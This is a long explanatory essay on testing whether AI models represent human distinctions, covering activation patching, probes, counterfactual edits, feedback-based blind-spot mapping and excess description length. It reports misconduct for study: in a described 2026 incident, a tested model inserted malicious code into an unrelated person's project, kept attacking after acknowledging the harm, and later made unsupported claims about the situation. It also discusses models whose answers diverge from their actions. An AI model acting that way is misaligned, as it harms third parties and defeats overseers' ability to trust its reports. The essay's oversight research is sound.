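Proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis hold that some categories are efficient for any system that has to predict the world. A tree's parts move and grow together, so a system that treats the tree as one object needs less information to predict what will happen to it. Proponents apply the same reasoning to values. People act on their goals, so an AI that predicts human behaviour well should have something in its model that corresponds to those goals. If they are right, most human distinctions have a fairly short translation into the AI's own representations, and training only has to find it.

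Others expect an AI's concepts to be so foreign that they can't be usefully translated into human ones. Instructions such as "be helpful" would then attach to one of the AI's own categories that only happened to match the human one during training. Probes and feature labels would pick up loose correlations that break down in new situations.

The best objection to the first view is that it works for concepts like trees and electrons but may not work for concepts that depend on the person using them. For example, whether an explanation is easy to understand depends on the reader's abilities. An AI might sort explanations by which of its own methods can handle them, and have no category that matches what people find easy. Many values seem to depend on people in this way. Proponents answer that an AI that has to predict what people will find easy needs the human category too, even if it uses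 a different one for itself. But the goals that best predict behaviour may be the ones people act on, which often differ from the values they would endorse.

The strongest reply to the second view is that foreignness comes in degrees. Two people also differ in what they mean by "helpful", yet they can work together. The argument for disaster holds only if the gap between people and AI is too large for training to bridge, and that does not follow from differences in how the two came about.

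The evidence so far is mixed. In their study of fine-tuning on single values, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the same values resemble each other in different models. The average correlation was 0.84 across combinations of four models and two training methods, which suggests that the models relate values to each other in similar ways. But the models come from only two families and presumably learned from much of the same text, and their similarity does not show that people relate values in the same way. Work on metamers found more differences between models, which often failed to recognize each other's metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that what a model ignores is peculiar to that model. However, they studied vision and speech models trained on narrow tasks, so their results may be weak evidence about systems trained on a large share of everything people have written.

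More data of the same kind may not show whether a model's concept matches the human one. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which. Similarly, a model could match people on every thread in a test of consent and still have a concept that differs from theirs in a case the test didn't include.

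#### When the AI's model is richer than the teacher's

A different problem arises if the AI makes distinctions that people do not. Suppose its model of the world separates two situations that look the same on video. In one, there is a cat in the room. In the other, someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. Overseers train the AI to answer questions about the room, using footage from working cameras. Two rules fit this training. The AI could translate its model into human terms and report whether there is a cat, or it could predict what a person would conclude from the video. The rules give different answers only when the footage is false, and then only the first rule is right.

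Training may favour whichever rule is simpler. Giving the answer people would believe requires a model of how people interpret videos, while giving the true answer requires a translation between two different pictures of the world, which could be very complicated. An AI might therefore learn to give the answer people would believe, even though its activations contain the truth. Training would then have created a blind spot of the unused kind.

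One reply is that the translation may require little extra. The AI's picture and the human one describe the same world, so an AI that has its own picture and the translation can largely work out the human one. It also needs to model people anyway. Another reply is that overseers could use AI assistants to add better sensors until predicting people's conclusions becomes harder than translating. This works only if adding good sensors is easier than fooling them.

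If people cannot understand everything in the AI's model, that might also matter less than it seems. For example, an AI could know which bacteria are making a patient ill when its overseers know only that the patient is coughing. But events that people cannot understand may be dangerous only when they lead to consequences that people can understand, such as the patient's death, and overseers can ask the AI about those.

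People would rate the two videos as identical, but the model's activations for them might be far apart. To find the fake cat using similarity ratings, overseers would therefore also need to inspect pairs that people consider the same but the model separates widely. Many of these pairs will differ only in trivial ways, such as wording or image compression, but some may differ in a fact that the raters had no way to see.

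## Counterfactual tests: changing one thing and watching the response

To test whether a distinction affects what the model does, an overseer can change only the fact in question and see whether the model's answer changes. The two inputs form a counterfactual pair. Probes and similarity comparisons don't show whether a distinction has this effect.

### Building a pair

The phone assistant's overseers might start with an email thread in which Maria writes, "Yes, you can give Tom my number," and change her reply to "No, please don't give Tom my number." The edit is valid if it reverses which action the overseers consider right and changes no other fact relevant to that judgment. Both versions should also read like real email, because a model may react to a sentence just because it is odd.

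A model could pass this pair by looking only for the words "yes" and "no." A better pair keeps Maria's words the same and changes who is asking. She writes, "You can give my number to Tom but not to Ravi," and the request comes from Tom in one version and Ravi in the other. Other threads should swap the two names in her message, so that a model can't pass by favouring Tom.

The overseers also need control edits, which change something that shouldn't matter, such as how Maria signs off, because models change some verdicts for no good reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models assigned blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is within ordinary noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on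 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Retelling a post from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, although the events were the same.

If the overseers removed Maria's consent and a tenth of the assistant's answers changed, they would learn almost nothing, because even a change in a quarter of the answers could be a reaction to wording.

An AI model wrote the Reddit edits, which is a cheap way to produce thousands of them. Two people then checked whether a sample of 100 preserved the central conflict, made unintended changes or contained awkward text. Both found that every edit in the sample preserved the conflict, and 94% passed all the checks.

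### Reading the result

The overseers run the model on both versions and compare the activations as well as the answers, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Activations | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes | The model uses the distinction, or something else that the edit changed |
| Change | Stays the same | The distinction reaches the model, but later layers can't extract it or don't use it |
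| Stay the same | Stays the same | The distinction never arrived, or disappeared before the point of measurement |
| Stay the same | Changes | The overseers measured the wrong layer or token, or the answer varies by chance |

The last outcome is impossible if they record everything, because a model computes its answer from its activations.

Almost every edit alters the activations at least slightly, so a difference alone shouldn't count as a change. A more useful test is whether the output of a probe trained on other threads switches from "consent" to "no consent", and whether it does so more than after a control edit.

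An edit can shift the odds between two answers without changing which one the model gives, so the test should also measure those odds. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The difference between two logits, or margin, is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. If "refuse" scores 2 higher than "disclose", the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to refuse. An edit that moves the margin from −3 to −1 has made refusal more likely, even though the assistant still gives out the number.

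### Copying a state from one run into the other

Even if both the activations and the answer change, the overseers don't know that one caused the other. Activation interchange, also called activation patching, tests this directly:

1. Run the model on the version with consent and record its margin.
2. Run it on the version without consent and record both its margin and its activations.
3. Run the first version again, but at one layer and token, replace the activations with those from the second version.
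4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the new margin.

Suppose the margin for refusing is −2 with consent and +1 without it, and the swap at layer 20 gives −0.5. Then

share of the effect = (−0.5 − (−2)) / (1 − (−2)) = 0.5,

so the copied state was enough to produce half of the difference. The overseers can repeat this for every layer, and for different positions in the text. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025), which studies how models judge whether a document answers a query, swaps states at the document, the query, the instructions and the last token. It also describes constructing the prompt pairs as a significant challenge. One difficulty is that the two versions should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

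### The ostrich with three legs

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies all these steps to models that answer questions about pictures. It uses 197 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and an edited one. In one pair, an ostrich has two legs in the normal picture and three in the edited one, and the question for both is how many legs the animal has. In other pairs, the edit changes the pieces on a chessboard or the elements of a flag or logo.

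Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, gave the right count for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 images, it gave the same answer for the edited version. Rewording the question as a command ("Count the legs of this animal") made little difference.

To test whether the model represented the true count internally, the researchers trained a small neural network as a probe at each of the language model's 36 layers. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly, then applied them to the edited pictures. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar answer, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For the seven-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. The researchers counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photographs.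 Each case had several chances to qualify because one such layer was enough, but the result still suggests that many of these errors were not failures to detect the extra leg. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the familiar count.

#### When the count starts to matter

For each pair, the researchers then compared how far the edit moved the probe's margin toward the true count with how far it moved the model's own margin. If a layer's reading matters for the answer, pairs with a large internal change should also show a large change in the output. An increase of one standard deviation in the internal change went with an increase in the output margin of only 0.12 in layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B showed the same late connection, though it began at different depths.

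Such a correlation could have a common cause, so Zhou and colleagues also swapped states in the smaller model. They ran it on the normal picture and replaced the model's state at the last token of the prompt with the one from the edited picture. Swaps in the early and middle layers hardly changed the answer. The average shift toward the true count was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27, and 0.301 at the end of the network. Nearly all the increase at layer 27 came from its attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions.

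The figure of 0.301 also shows that the model reacted weakly. The model reads its answer from the last token's final state, so replacing that state reproduces the whole effect of showing it the edited picture. The extra leg therefore multiplied the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only e^0.301, or about 1.35, on average, which is rarely enough to change an answer.

These swaps copied only the last token's state from the edited picture. The states at the image positions still came from the normal picture, so after a swap in a middle layer, later attention steps could draw on the states for the two-legged ostrich and overwrite the copied count. The model may therefore use information that the middle layers hold at the image positions. Swapping the states at those positions would test this.

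#### What training changed

The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model with reinforcement learning on pictures of this kind, and its accuracy on the analysed subset rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. When they transplanted only the middle layers of the fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy reached 24.3%. Accuracy improved most as they extended the transplant to the final 14 to 20 layers. This fits the idea that the original model had the information but used it poorly. However, the training and test pictures came from the same collection, and training included 30 slightly altered copies of each image, so the model may have memorized some of the answers.

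#### The blur test

Researchers rarely have an edited version of every picture in a benchmark, so Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outlines remained, and counted the answers that never changed. Averaged over the benchmarks, these were 32.2% of the answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for the 7B version and 48.1% for LLaVA. Chance matches are unlikely because an answer had to stay the same at every step. A model guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would have a less than 1% chance of repeating its original answer at all seven.

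On RePOPE, whose questions are about whether an object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, while accuracy on the unchanged answers was 93.3%. Unchanged answers are the ones the model gave to the sharp picture, so they were bound to be about as accurate as its answers usually are. The number of answers that never changed is more informative than their accuracy.

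Blurring is also a weaker test than adding a leg because it removes evidence without making a different answer correct. A model may reasonably keep its answer if colours and rough shapes are enough to support it. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about their other tests, in which they covered parts of the image or removed its colour.

### Where does the information stop?

Blurring only the relevant part of a picture makes the test more specific. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), a program found the object a question was about, such as a spoon, and blurred just that region. Zhang tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and measured how much the blur changed their next-token probabilities. On three visual perception benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. When Zhang blurred whole images for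 one of the models, that share dropped to 6%, so the model was not ignoring the pictures altogether.

Zhang then took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive and trained a linear probe on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same questions. Zhang calls the difference between the two figures the gap, which was between 0.66 and 0.71 for every model.

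The size of that gap is misleading, because a probe that guessed at random would still produce a gap of 0.39 to 0.48. Zhang chose the questions because one model had not reacted to them, and models tend to be insensitive to the same questions, so we should expect low rates of change for the others too. More importantly, the probes detected blur. An encoder can register that part of a picture is blurry without representing whether it contains a spoon, so these probes are weaker evidence than ones that read out the correct count.

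*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes to look for the point of failure at three stages: the vision encoder, the projection that converts its output for the language model, and the output of the language model (the decoder). The table shows percentage accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters. Chance accuracy is about 7% for breeds and species and 25% for the other tasks.

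| Task | Encoder | Projection | Decoder | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the decoder causes the failures on breeds and counting. They suggest it had too little relevant training, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. They attribute the failures on spatial relations to the encoder, as Tong and colleagues had in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

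The spatial result doesn't support that conclusion. The written answers were more accurate than the encoder probe, reaching 74% with a 13-billion-parameter decoder. A decoder can't recover information about a picture that its encoder has lost, and a language model that received no picture scored only 25.6%. So the encoder must have kept more than the probe found. The researchers had averaged the encoder's output over the whole image, which can hide where things are. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 can tell left from right using an unchanged CLIP encoder, which also suggests that the encoder keeps spatial information.

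The studies differ on what happens after the encoder. Fu and colleagues could recover the answer at every layer, while Chandhok and colleagues found that much of the information was no longer readable at the decoder's output. Zhou and colleagues could read the count in the middle of the decoder, but found that the familiar answer tended to override it near the end. Zhang's method can't show where in the language model the signal fails.

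Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. When a model counts the legs of an ostrich, the picture conflicts with a strong expectation, while naming a dog breed requires knowing a rare word. The choice of layer and the averaging of activations also matter. An overseer who sees a model fail on one visual distinction therefore learns little about where it fails on another, and replacing the encoder might help with only one of them.

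### Changing one moral fact

The same method works for text about values. The overseer edits a fact that should change the moral verdict, then compares the change in the model's verdict with the change in people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. The table gives average ratings for people and for GPT-4o-mini.

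| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Spends federal taxes on an extension to his *home* → *city* | −3.09 → −0.01 | −3.88 → −3.63 |
| Sets traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

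On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. An overseer who tested only those scenarios would have concluded that the models shared human moral judgement almost perfectly. The edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but moved GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings moved by 1.18, and those of a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on ten million human responses from psychology experiments moved by 1.25.

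All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer models. GPT-4o-mini may have failed to register the word "rightfully", or it may have registered it and rated the campaign highly anyway, and the result doesn't show which. In a model with open weights, running both versions through a probe for whether the prisoners were guilty could help distinguish the two.

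#### A larger test with milder edits

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They made three kinds of edit to the dilemmas. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third turned strangers into people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" became "your family". An AI model wrote the edits under instructions to keep the possible actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

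Each model answered every version 60 times, across three phrasings of the question and both orders of the options. The measure was

shift = probability of breaking the rule after the edit − probability before it.

Most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15. The researchers could detect effects this small only because they averaged over so many answers. The statement of benefits had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people responded most strongly to personal closeness, with a shift of 0.122, and least to the benefits, with a shift of 0.083.

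Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the edits as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes-2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts tracked human shifts more closely for two of the three kinds of edit. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models, but these results and those of Schröder and colleagues are a good reason not to infer how a model will respond to a morally relevant fact from its verdicts on fixed scenarios.

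A model's overseers have to decide in advance which edits should change its answer, because human responses are not always the right target. For example, people are more willing to break a rule for their own family, but the overseers of a legal assistant might want it to treat family and strangers alike.

An answer can also change in the right direction without the model seeing the situation as people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models broadly matched people's verdicts on whistleblowers but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers. Models' decisions can also differ from their judgements. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models were about as willing as people to hold patients responsible for harmful behaviour, but did not act on that judgement in healthcare decisions. Overseers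 should therefore test the action they care about and also ask about the model's reasons.

#### Swapping states in moral text

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) combined moral edits with activation interchange in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional 40 harmful and 40 helpful side effects were on a scale from 0 to 10.

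Three pretrained models with seven to nine billion parameters rated harmful and helpful scenarios almost equally, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.51. The fine-tuned versions had gaps of 1.60 to 3.83, compared with 3.15 for people. Fine-tuning also moved the average activations for the two kinds further apart, mostly in the middle and late layers. When the researchers replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one well-chosen layer with those of its pretrained version, the gap shrank to 0.03 or less.

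Their procedure does not establish their conclusion that the effect is localized in a specific set of layers. It feeds the pretrained model's activations at a given layer into the fine-tuned model, which finishes the computation, so it undoes the fine-tuning of that layer and every layer below it. The gap would also be zero if the swap had disrupted the model so that it gave every scenario the same rating. The researchers checked for general damage and report only small average losses on four standard benchmarks, though Mistral-7B's score on one of them, TruthfulQA, fell from 56% to 46%.

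*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studies agents that write down a safety judgement, such as "block", before choosing an action. It swaps internal states between matched runs of the same model at the point of judgement. In Mistral and Gemma models, the swap changed the judgement researchers could read from the internal state but hardly affected the choice of action, as long as the written word stayed the same. When the swap changed the written word, Mistral's preferred action changed sharply. The action seems to have depended more on the written word than on the state behind it, so training that only improved the internal judgement might not make such an agent safer.

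### Edits that change more than one thing

Any edit changes more than the fact it is meant to change. A picture of a three-legged ostrich is also a strange picture, and may contain traces of the editing software. Adding vivid descriptions of suffering makes a dilemma longer as well as sadder. Several of Schröder and colleagues' scenarios became absurd after editing, including one in which an "elderly mosquito" was left outside a lift and another in which a wife was forbidden to meet aliens. People can work out what such a sentence means, but a model may treat it as a mistake and respond to the usual version instead. The instructions told the models that strange wording was not an error, but that may not have been enough.

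The best protection is to express the same fact in many ways. Maria can refuse politely or bluntly, in one word or a paragraph, or by saying that her number is only for emergencies. If the assistant responds to all of these and to none of the control edits, it is unlikely to be responding to a particular phrase. It also helps to edit in both directions, turning real refusals into consent as well, so that the edited version isn't always the unnatural one.

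One pair of cases isn't enough to test some distinctions, such as the bank assistant's rule that the asker must own the account. If the overseers change the asker from Ann to Bob and keep Ann's account, the right answer changes from yes to no, but an assistant that just trusts Ann and distrusts Bob will pass. Testing all four combinations of asker and account would catch the mistake.

### States the model would never produce

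Interchange has a similar problem inside the network. After a swap, part of the model's state comes from one situation and the rest from another, a combination that may never occur in normal use. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a state from the picture of the three-legged ostrich, the rest of the network's state still came from the two-legged one. The model may respond differently to such a mixture than to either picture.

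The problem is worse when researchers use noise instead of a matched input. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) starts with a corrupted picture and restores one piece of the state from the clean picture. It measures the same share of the effect as in the phone example. In Qwen-2.5, the most influential piece restored 54% of the effect on average after one kind of noise and 80% after blurring. In LLaVA-1.5 the order was reversed, with 95% after noise and 64% after blurring. The choice of corruption therefore affects how important a state appears to be.

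The same paper reports that the influential pieces often lay outside the object in question. Its measure of overlap exaggerates this, because a small patch that lies entirely within a large object still gets a low score. But some highly influential patches did not touch the object at all. An overseer who swaps only the states for the relevant part of an image, or for the sentence in which Maria refuses, could miss where the model stores the information.

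*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) collects similar warnings from earlier work on language models. Results depend on the pair of prompts, how much of the state the researcher swaps, and how the researcher measures the answer. A successful swap shows that a state contributes to the answer in that set-up, but it doesn't show how the model works in general. A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because other positions may still carry the original fact.

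To reduce the risk, the phone assistant's overseers should take the replacement state from a matched thread, rather than from noise or another model, and swap in both directions. Replacing a state with itself should have no effect, as Zhou and colleagues confirmed for their own code. Swapping in a state from a different thread in which Maria also agrees should change the answer very little. If it changes the answer as much as a state from a thread in which she refuses, the assistant is reacting to the disruption and not to the missing consent.

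## Testing by behaviour: corrections, questions and trial training

Probes and activation swaps require access to a model's internal activations, which overseers do not always have. Overseers can also use the model's behaviour to look for blind spots. They can correct its mistakes as it acts, ask it questions, or briefly train a copy to see how fast it learns.

### Mapping blind spots from corrections

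Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who gave the example of the car and the ambulance, use an expert's feedback to predict where an agent trained in a simulator will go wrong. The expert perceives the real state of the world, s_real. The agent perceives only a simplified state, s_sim, and many real states look the same to it. Let π_sim be the policy it learned in the simulator, and let A(s, a) be 0 if the expert finds action a acceptable in state s and 1 if not. Then s_sim is a blind spot, written B(s_sim) = 1, if

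A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one s_real that maps to s_sim.

This definition also covers states where the agent's action is wrong in every matching real situation. In those states, the agent needs a different action, not a new feature. A conflict is the sign of a missing distinction. The expert accepts an action on one visit and rejects the same action on another, although the agent describes both situations identically. An inconsistent expert would produce the same pattern.

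The agent can collect labels in several ways. With corrections, it acts while the expert watches and interrupts any unacceptable action, and silence counts as approval. With demonstrations, the expert acts and the agent notes each state where it would have done something else. These labels are noisier because both actions may be acceptable. The expert can remove that ambiguity by judging the agent's intended actions afterwards. For comparison, the researchers also collected either the expert's verdicts or just the expert's own actions at randomly chosen states. They concede that a real person would not give feedback that way.

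If a state's labels were 0, 0, 1, 0, a majority vote would classify it as safe. That is wrong if the labels are verdicts on the agent's action, since a single rejection makes the state a blind spot. If they come from demonstrations, the 1 may only mean that the expert had another good option. The researchers therefore use the Dawid–Skene algorithm to combine the labels, estimating together how reliable the labels are and which states are blind spots. The algorithm starts from the average label in each state and uses it to estimate how often blind spots and safe states produce each label. It then reclassifies the states using those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. When the labels are direct verdicts, the researchers set the probability of a rejection in a safe state to zero.

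The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict which unlabelled states are blind spots. To stop it from calling every state safe when blind spots are rare, they added extra copies of the blind-spot examples to its training data, then set its threshold so that it flagged a realistic share of states. The prediction works only if the hidden feature tends to occur with something the agent can perceive, as being an ambulance does with being a large vehicle.

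#### Results in two games

The researchers tested the method in two simple games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The test version adds bad fruit that the agent should avoid, but the agent receives only the fruit's position, not its type. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and has learned to fly high. The test version adds copper pipes, where the agent should fly low, but the agent can't observe what a pipe is made of. A program with full information played the expert. The strict version of this expert accepted only the best action, while the lenient version objected only to more serious mistakes.

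The table gives F1 scores for Catcher on states that the expert's feedback had not covered. F1 is 1 if the classifier finds every blind spot with no false alarms, and falls as misses and false alarms increase.

| Feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts at random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Expert's actions at random states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.45 | 0.15 |
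| Demonstrations alone | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Demonstrations and corrections did worse than random states because they cover only states that the expert or the agent visits. A good player avoids bad fruit, so demonstrations contain almost nothing about what to do near it. The agent moves towards all fruit, so it ends up near bad fruit too. Corrections follow the agent's path, which explains why they did much better than demonstrations when the expert was lenient.

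In a second test, whenever the classifier flagged a state, the agent asked the expert what to do. With the lenient expert in FlappyBird, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 12.7. The agent scored −125 with corrections, asking 14% of the time, and −186 with demonstrations alone, asking 23% of the time.

Demonstrations with review scored −373, worse than never asking. The review had approved the early states, where flying high was still acceptable, so the agent flew high without asking and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had covered. Even with corrections, the agent scored far below one that always asked, so the classifier must have missed many dangerous states. The games were also small, and the expert was simulated, so it never got tired or distracted.

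### Why safe labels cannot clear a state

One reliable rejection proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it is safe. Suppose a hidden hazard is present in 1% of visits to a state, independently each time. The probability that 100 observations all miss it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Reducing this probability to 5% takes about 300 observations. If the hazard is present in only one visit in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. The overseers don't know how rare the hazard is, so they can't tell how many observations would be enough.

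Approvals are still evidence. If the overseers initially think there is a 20% chance that a state hides a 1% hazard, then 100 approvals should lower their estimate to 0.2 × 0.37 / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8%.

The Dawid–Skene algorithm may lower it too far, because it assumes that all blind spots produce rejections at the same rate. Suppose the typical blind spot draws a rejection on 30% of visits. Ten approvals in a row would then look like nearly conclusive evidence that there is no blind spot, since a typical one would produce them only 3% of the time. But a blind spot whose hazard appears on 1% of visits would produce them 90% of the time, so the algorithm is most likely to miss the rarest hazards.

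The phone assistant's correct decisions on 100 ordinary threads are weak evidence that it will handle the rare thread in which an employee withdraws consent. Writing such threads is quicker than waiting for them to occur in real use, but the overseers first have to think of them. Watching real use can turn up cases that nobody thought of.

### Asking the model

Overseers can also ask a language model directly, for instance, "Has Maria agreed to share her number with Tom?" A wrong answer doesn't show that the model fails to represent the distinction. Liang and colleagues tested models on technical drawings and found that they often answered badly, although probes could read much more from their activations. A right answer can also mislead, because the question points to a distinction the model might not work out on its own during a task, and the answer may not affect what the model does next.

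An incident in July 2026 shows how far a model's answers and actions can diverge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full technical account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

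The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

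With about four clarifications, the model started to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications did not make it attack less often. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

This result suggests that the model did not use the distinction when choosing its actions. Its answers changed when the researchers added the clarifications, which suggests that the distinction had reached the model and was not hard to extract, at least when a question required it. The model also still responded to the summary when acting, since adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 runs out of 25.

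The model may still have handled the fact differently while it was working. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn of the replay, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A model can apparently answer correctly at the start of a task and wrongly later. The replay was also a simulation, and if the model suspected this, it may have acted differently than in a real case. Overseers who rely on questions should therefore repeat them when the model acts, and check whether the action fits the answer.

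The wording of the question also affects the result. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models.

### Trial training

A test that takes more work is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of examples and see how quickly it improves. If the phone assistant already represents consent, training only has to connect that representation to its decisions, and a few examples may be enough. Researchers call this elicitation. If the assistant doesn't represent consent, training has to build the representation first, which should take longer. Researchers call this teaching. The speed of learning is therefore some evidence of whether the model already represented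 the distinction.

Accuracy before and after training can't separate a model that represents a distinction but can't express it from one that lacks it, because both may start at chance and end with the same score. They differ in how much they need to learn from the training labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this.

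#### Excess description length

Suppose the model trains on n examples, where x_i is an input and y_i is its correct label. Let θ_i be the model's parameters after i examples and θ* its parameters at the end of training. The loss ℓ is again −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label. Then

MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ),

EDL = MDL − n · L_test(θ*).

MDL is the description length from the section on probing, with the whole model in place of the probe. It adds up the model's loss, in bits, on each label just before the model trains on it. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples, so the second term is its expected total loss on n new labels. The difference, the excess description length, estimates how many bits of what the model absorbed from the training labels also help it with new cases.

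In an invented example, two assistants train on the same 400 email threads and update their parameters after every 100. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per thread, the same as giving "consent" and "no consent" equal probability, and both finish at 0.2 bits.

| Threads used | Assistant A: loss on new threads | Assistant A: EDL per thread | Assistant B: loss on new threads | Assistant B: EDL per thread |
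|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Encoding the labels takes assistant A 100 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 170 bits. Its finished model would need 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits to encode as many new labels, so its EDL is 170 − 80 = 90 bits. Assistant B takes 100 + 90 + 70 + 40 = 300 bits, which gives an EDL of 220 bits. According to Donoway and colleagues, elicitation produces a small total EDL, and the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows. Teaching produces a large total EDL, and the EDL per example may rise for a while. Assistant A fits the pattern for elicitation, and assistant B fits the pattern for teaching.

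The paper works through several simplified cases that help interpret such numbers. If the labels are random, the model can memorize them, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. With two possible labels, it takes about 400 bits to encode 400 random labels and would still take 400 to encode 400 new ones, so the EDL is zero. This makes random labels a useful control. If training goes on so long that the model gets worse on new cases, the EDL can be negative.

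A model may also need to learn the format of the answer. If the phone assistant has to reply in a set phrase, its loss will fall quickly over the first few examples whether or not it represents consent. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Some distinctions consist of many separate cases. If consent came in 20 equally common forms and the assistant needed an example of each, it would take about 72 threads on average. EDL rises fastest as the examples get close to covering every form, which is one reason EDL per example can go up during teaching.

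Rare cases barely affect the total, just as they barely affect a model's average prediction loss, so the overseers should calculate the EDL separately for the cases they worry about most.

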